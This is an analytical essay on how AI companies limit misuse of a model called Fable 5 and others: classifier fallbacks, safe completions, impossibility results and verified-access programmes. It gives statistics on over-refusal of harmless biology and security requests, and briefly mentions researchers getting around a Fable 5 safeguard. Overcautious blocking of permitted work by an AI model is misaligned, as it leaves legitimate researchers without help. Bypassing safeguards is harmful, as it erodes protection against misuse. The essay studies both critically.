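With the cruder classifier, catching most of the last 1% of dangerous requests means blocking more than half of all harmless ones. The better classifier catches just as many dangerous requests and blocks far fewer harmless ones. A company can always reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but unless it also improves the classifier, it then misses more dangerous requests.

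Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that describe which content to allow, to spell out harmless uses in more detail. It also consulted experts, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. In August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, symptoms or biology homework. Questions that still triggered a fallback now went to Opus 5, a weaker model.

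So most of the fallbacks at launch came from the first classifier being imprecise. Anthropic knew this, and argues that waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figure for those it misses. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from accepting more risk.

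Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic gives two examples of why those subjects are harder. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In both cases the dangerous step is part of the useful work, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would detect a dangerous step in the request.

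Anthropic doesn't count a vaccine researcher's blocked question as a false positive, because it intends to block dual-use requests. Even if the classifier had no false positives by this definition, she still wouldn't get an answer from Fable 5. The 85% figure may not describe her experience either. Anthropic later described it as the drop in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and most of her questions aren't of that kind.

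### Finding flaws but not exploiting them

In September 2026 Anthropic released a new version of the model and changed which cybersecurity requests it allowed. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users could now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in software, but not to write exploits, the programs that use a vulnerability to break in. This change and a more precise classifier reduced the cybersecurity safeguards' interventions by about 60% per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

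This boundary is sensible because a defender has to find a flaw to fix it but often doesn't need a working attack, while an attacker needs both. But an attacker who learns where the flaw is may be able to write the exploit without help, and a defender sometimes needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Fable 5.1 also still redirects penetration testing, in which a firm hires experts to attack its own systems, to an Opus model.

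The same goes for searching compiled programs for flaws without their source code. One plausible reason is that a program's owner usually has the source code and an outsider often doesn't. If so, the type of file is weak evidence of who is asking. It is even weaker for open-source software, because anyone can download the code.

The safeguards still reduced performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same model.

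Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted users. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the safeguards reduced the score on a scientific research test only from 75.3% to 74.6%. The losses are larger in the restricted subjects. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%. On a protein design test, they scored 85.1% and 82.6%. Both Opus figures are for a version without safeguards, so the public might get worse results.

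### Giving part of the answer

OpenAI has tried changing how much of the answer the user gets, rather than which model answers, as a fallback does. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a way to train models to give as much help as a safety policy allows, without first judging whether the user is good or bad.

OpenAI's older models learned to either comply or refuse depending on a request's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues give an example about igniting fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered one request in full, with specifications, but flatly refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same facts, even though the answer was equally dangerous in both cases.

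The new training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The model then practises, and each of its responses earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer would be perfectly helpful but a serious violation, so that *h* = 1 and *s* = 0. It earns nothing. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, while a general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, but the model also gains little by refusing everything.

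Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in that one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, the version with safe completions was safer and slightly more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was equally safe and about half a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4.

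People who compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts agreed with the automatic grader. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the other, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers also seem to have become less harmful. On biological prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may explain only part of that change.

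Yuan and colleagues averaged the helpfulness scores only over safe responses, and a response could score 2 out of 4 for offering safety advice without doing the task. The largest gain, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, which the model isn't supposed to fulfill. The results show that safe completions are better than curt refusals, but they don't show that legitimate users usually got the help they requested.

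Limiting detail works when the useful task needs less detail than the harmful one. A student can learn how a toxin affects the body without learning how to produce it, but a toxicologist who has to produce a sample for an experiment needs the production instructions that the model leaves out.

### Context the model can't see

Sometimes even a fully detailed answer contains nothing harmful. In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether a use is harmful usually depends on facts outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails somebody a link to a malicious website. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a page. The criminal never shows the model the malicious page, so the model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

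They make a similar point about disinformation. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a true news story and add the misleading context later. A teacher who wants AI to stop doing homework has the same difficulty, because the model has no information about whether an essay is homework. But a few outputs, such as images of child sexual abuse, are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them.

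Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that most defences against misuse should be placed where the harm would happen. For example, email scanners can check the link that the model never saw. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is easier for a company to identify malicious customers later, by examining hundreds of requests from one account, than to judge a single request in real time.

In their biology example, they argued that information about pathogens was already easy to find, and that the hard parts for a terrorist were practical, such as growing cells in a laboratory. Anthropic now reports that Fable 5 can give operational support with some biological tasks and could provide significant help that an attacker wouldn't find elsewhere, which weakens that argument. But they also argued that most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary bioengineering, so a model could be sure of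 not helping only if it refused the whole subject. Two years later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly the whole subject blocked.

Models see more context than they used to, including long conversations, files and the results of their own work as agents. This context helps only to the extent that an attacker can't fake it.

### When attackers can copy everything

In *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this problem to derive a lower limit on how much help attackers get. They assume that the safeguard must decide before anyone uses the answer, that the same answer can help a professional or an attacker, and that an attacker can imitate a harmless request and the history that led up to it.

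The simplest version of the argument is short. Let *q* be the share of legitimate requests that get a useful answer. An attacker who copies everything the safeguard sees gets useful answers at the same rate. Now let ρ be the least help that any useful answer gives an attacker, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for everything the attacker wanted. Then

average help to attackers ≥ ρ*q*

If 80% of legitimate requests get useful answers, and each of those answers gives an attacker at least half of what he wants, the attacker gets at least 40% of what he wants on average. A better classifier can't lower this figure, because it has no more information to use.

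The company can lower *q* by refusing more people, as Anthropic did in June. It can also look for useful answers with a smaller ρ, as OpenAI did with safe completions. ρ may be close to zero for general questions about toxins, but it is probably close to 1 for growing the pathogen in a live vaccine. In that case, the company can only choose how many people to refuse. Wu and colleagues conclude that useful capability, reliable safety and open access can't all coexist.

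The limit applies to the worst case. A classifier is still worth having if it catches careless attackers, who reveal their intent. The limit matters most for the attackers Anthropic worries about, who know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

All of this depends on ρ being above zero, but some advice might help defenders without helping attackers at all. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) examined this using games where a defender and an attacker can both read an AI's advice, and one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that in nearly all such games, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can fairly easily calculate the attacker's best strategy.

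Therefore, if an AI always gives the defender enough to find her best strategy, it can never keep the attacker from finding his. The proof assumes that the attacker can do every calculation the defender can, and can also easily calculate his best strategy from hers. It also assumes that the defender has no secret, such as a decryption key, that lets only her read the advice.

An AI can help defenders more by giving less complete advice. One of Mattsson and colleagues' examples has four equally likely situations. A defender who can identify the situation is certain to win in two of them, and an attacker who can identify it is certain to win in the other two. Each player wins half the time if the AI reveals nothing, and also if it always reveals the situation. If the AI instead names the situation only when that helps the defender, and otherwise reveals only that it is one of the other two,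 the attacker gains nothing from reading the same messages. The defender wins every time in the first two situations and half the time in the others, or 75% overall.

Here the coupling comes from revealing too much, and a designer can remove it only by knowing which facts favour the defender. The rule that Fable 5.1 may find software flaws but not exploit them is a rough guess at which facts those are. It is harder to think of a fact about growing a virus that would help only a vaccine maker.

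### A credential

The remaining option is to rely on evidence that an attacker can't copy. As an invented example, suppose 99% of legitimate users and 1% of attackers hold some credential, such as a verified job at a recognised laboratory. Assume also that the answers are as useful to attackers as to anyone else, so ρ is 1.

| Legitimate users answered | Fewest attackers answered without the credential | Fewest attackers answered with it |
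|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the company answers only users who have the credential, it reaches 99% of legitimate users and only 1% of attackers. To also reach half of the legitimate users who have no credential, it has to answer half of all requests that come without one. Nearly all attackers are in that group, so about half of all attackers would get answers too. The company can avoid helping any attackers only if no attacker has a credential or if it answers nobody.

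Now suppose a million legitimate users and 100 attackers each send one request. If the company answers only people with credentials, 990,000 legitimate users and one attacker get answers. The company turns away 99 attackers and 10,000 legitimate users, so about 99% of the people it turns away are legitimate. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm an attacker could do with an answer and how good an alternative those 10,000 users have.

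Wu and colleagues add that a credential should predict what someone will do with the answer. Proof of identity is weaker, because a passport can confirm who a virologist is without indicating what she plans to do.

An AI could also question its users. Mattsson and colleagues suggest asking for details that a genuine defender could easily supply. But an attacker can invent experiences, or behave well for a while to get better advice later. Such questions help only if the AI can verify the answers or if the pretence takes more effort than the advice is worth.

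### How the programmes work

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes combining credentials with a classifier that sorts answers by subject. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an organisational email address and confirmation from the institution, checked by an outside firm. If an unverified user's question clearly belonged to a restricted subject, the model would refuse and explain which credential was missing. In borderline cases, the model would answer and the company would keep a record for review. Wybitul also suggests using removable modules as the classifier, since a virology module would switch on when an answer needed virology.

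Anthropic runs two verification programmes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers in biology and medicine. Life scientists admitted to the programme can use Mythos for professional research, but the safeguards on other subjects stay in place. Anthropic set up the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add more, including some abroad. By November, security teams and life scientists could both apply for Mythos 5.2.

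Verified users also accept monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for misuse. This is a drawback for a drug company that doesn't want its unpublished research on somebody else's servers. Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the automatic checks on data in the customer's own cloud storage. The customer's staff would normally do any human review. This protects the customer's secrets better, but it relies more on the customer to investigate its own people.

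OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Applicants to its *Trusted access for life sciences* must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for their organisation. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission, which is a modest attempt to predict what they will do. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

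### Who is left out

The 1% of legitimate users who lack credentials are more likely than the rest to work in small laboratories, in countries the programme doesn't yet cover, or outside any institution. An epidemic might well begin near one of those laboratories. Wybitul acknowledges unequal access as a drawback of the approach, along with lost privacy and false positives. Publishing the requirements, as Wybitul suggests, would at least let people apply before they urgently need an answer.

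In August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists could still use only its Opus models. They may have been missing a lot by not having Mythos 5.1. When outside laboratories tested proteins it had designed to attach to 12 targets, nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that is typical in the field.

Some attackers will have good credentials, perhaps because they stole an account or are trusted employees. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state has real laboratories and scientists, so it could obtain convincing documents far more easily than a lone terrorist. Even if only 1% of attackers hold a credential, they may include the most dangerous ones. Allowing access only to American organisations makes it harder for a foreign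 state to get in, but it also excludes every honest researcher abroad.

### Who decides

Verification lets AI companies decide which scientists may use the best tools, and those companies may have interests of their own. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Mythos and Opus models for early steps in drug development at a time when the company still blocked life science research in its most capable model. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also set up a biology laboratory. None of this suggests that Anthropic has turned down a competitor to protect its own research, but a firm that develops drugs shouldn't be the only judge of which other drug developers get access.

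Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) objects that companies make these tradeoffs in secret and expect the public to trust them. It calls for publicly funded alternatives. Public models would make the choices easier to inspect, but if their parameters were open to everyone, nobody could check users' credentials. A more limited remedy would be an independent body that sets the requirements and hears appeals.

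In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026), the security researcher Niels Provos argues that Anthropic wants the government to make firms get permission to enter the frontier AI market. He says the rules would bind law-abiding American companies, while open-weight models spread the same capabilities beyond the government's reach.

### Models that answer anyway

If another model answers the same question for everyone, blocking that question on Fable inconveniences researchers without stopping attackers. The June export controls are a small example. Provos recounts that they followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around a safeguard on Fable 5. The method produced several known, minor vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic then stressed that less capable models had reproduced what the researchers reported. If so, the safeguard would have denied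 attackers little even if it had worked.

The objection is weaker where the best model is well ahead of the others. Anthropic's case for blocking virology requests is that Fable 5 could give an attacker help that is available nowhere else. While that is true, the block keeps this help from attackers, and also from vaccine researchers who can't get verified. Once an open-weight model catches up, both groups can get the help from that model, and the block on Fable 5 does little for safety.

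A company that takes this seriously would test rival models regularly and lift a restriction once it no longer prevents anything. It could also use its lead over open models to prepare. A vaccine laboratory with verified access might have a year to develop vaccines before attackers get an equivalent open model, but only if the company approves its application early enough.
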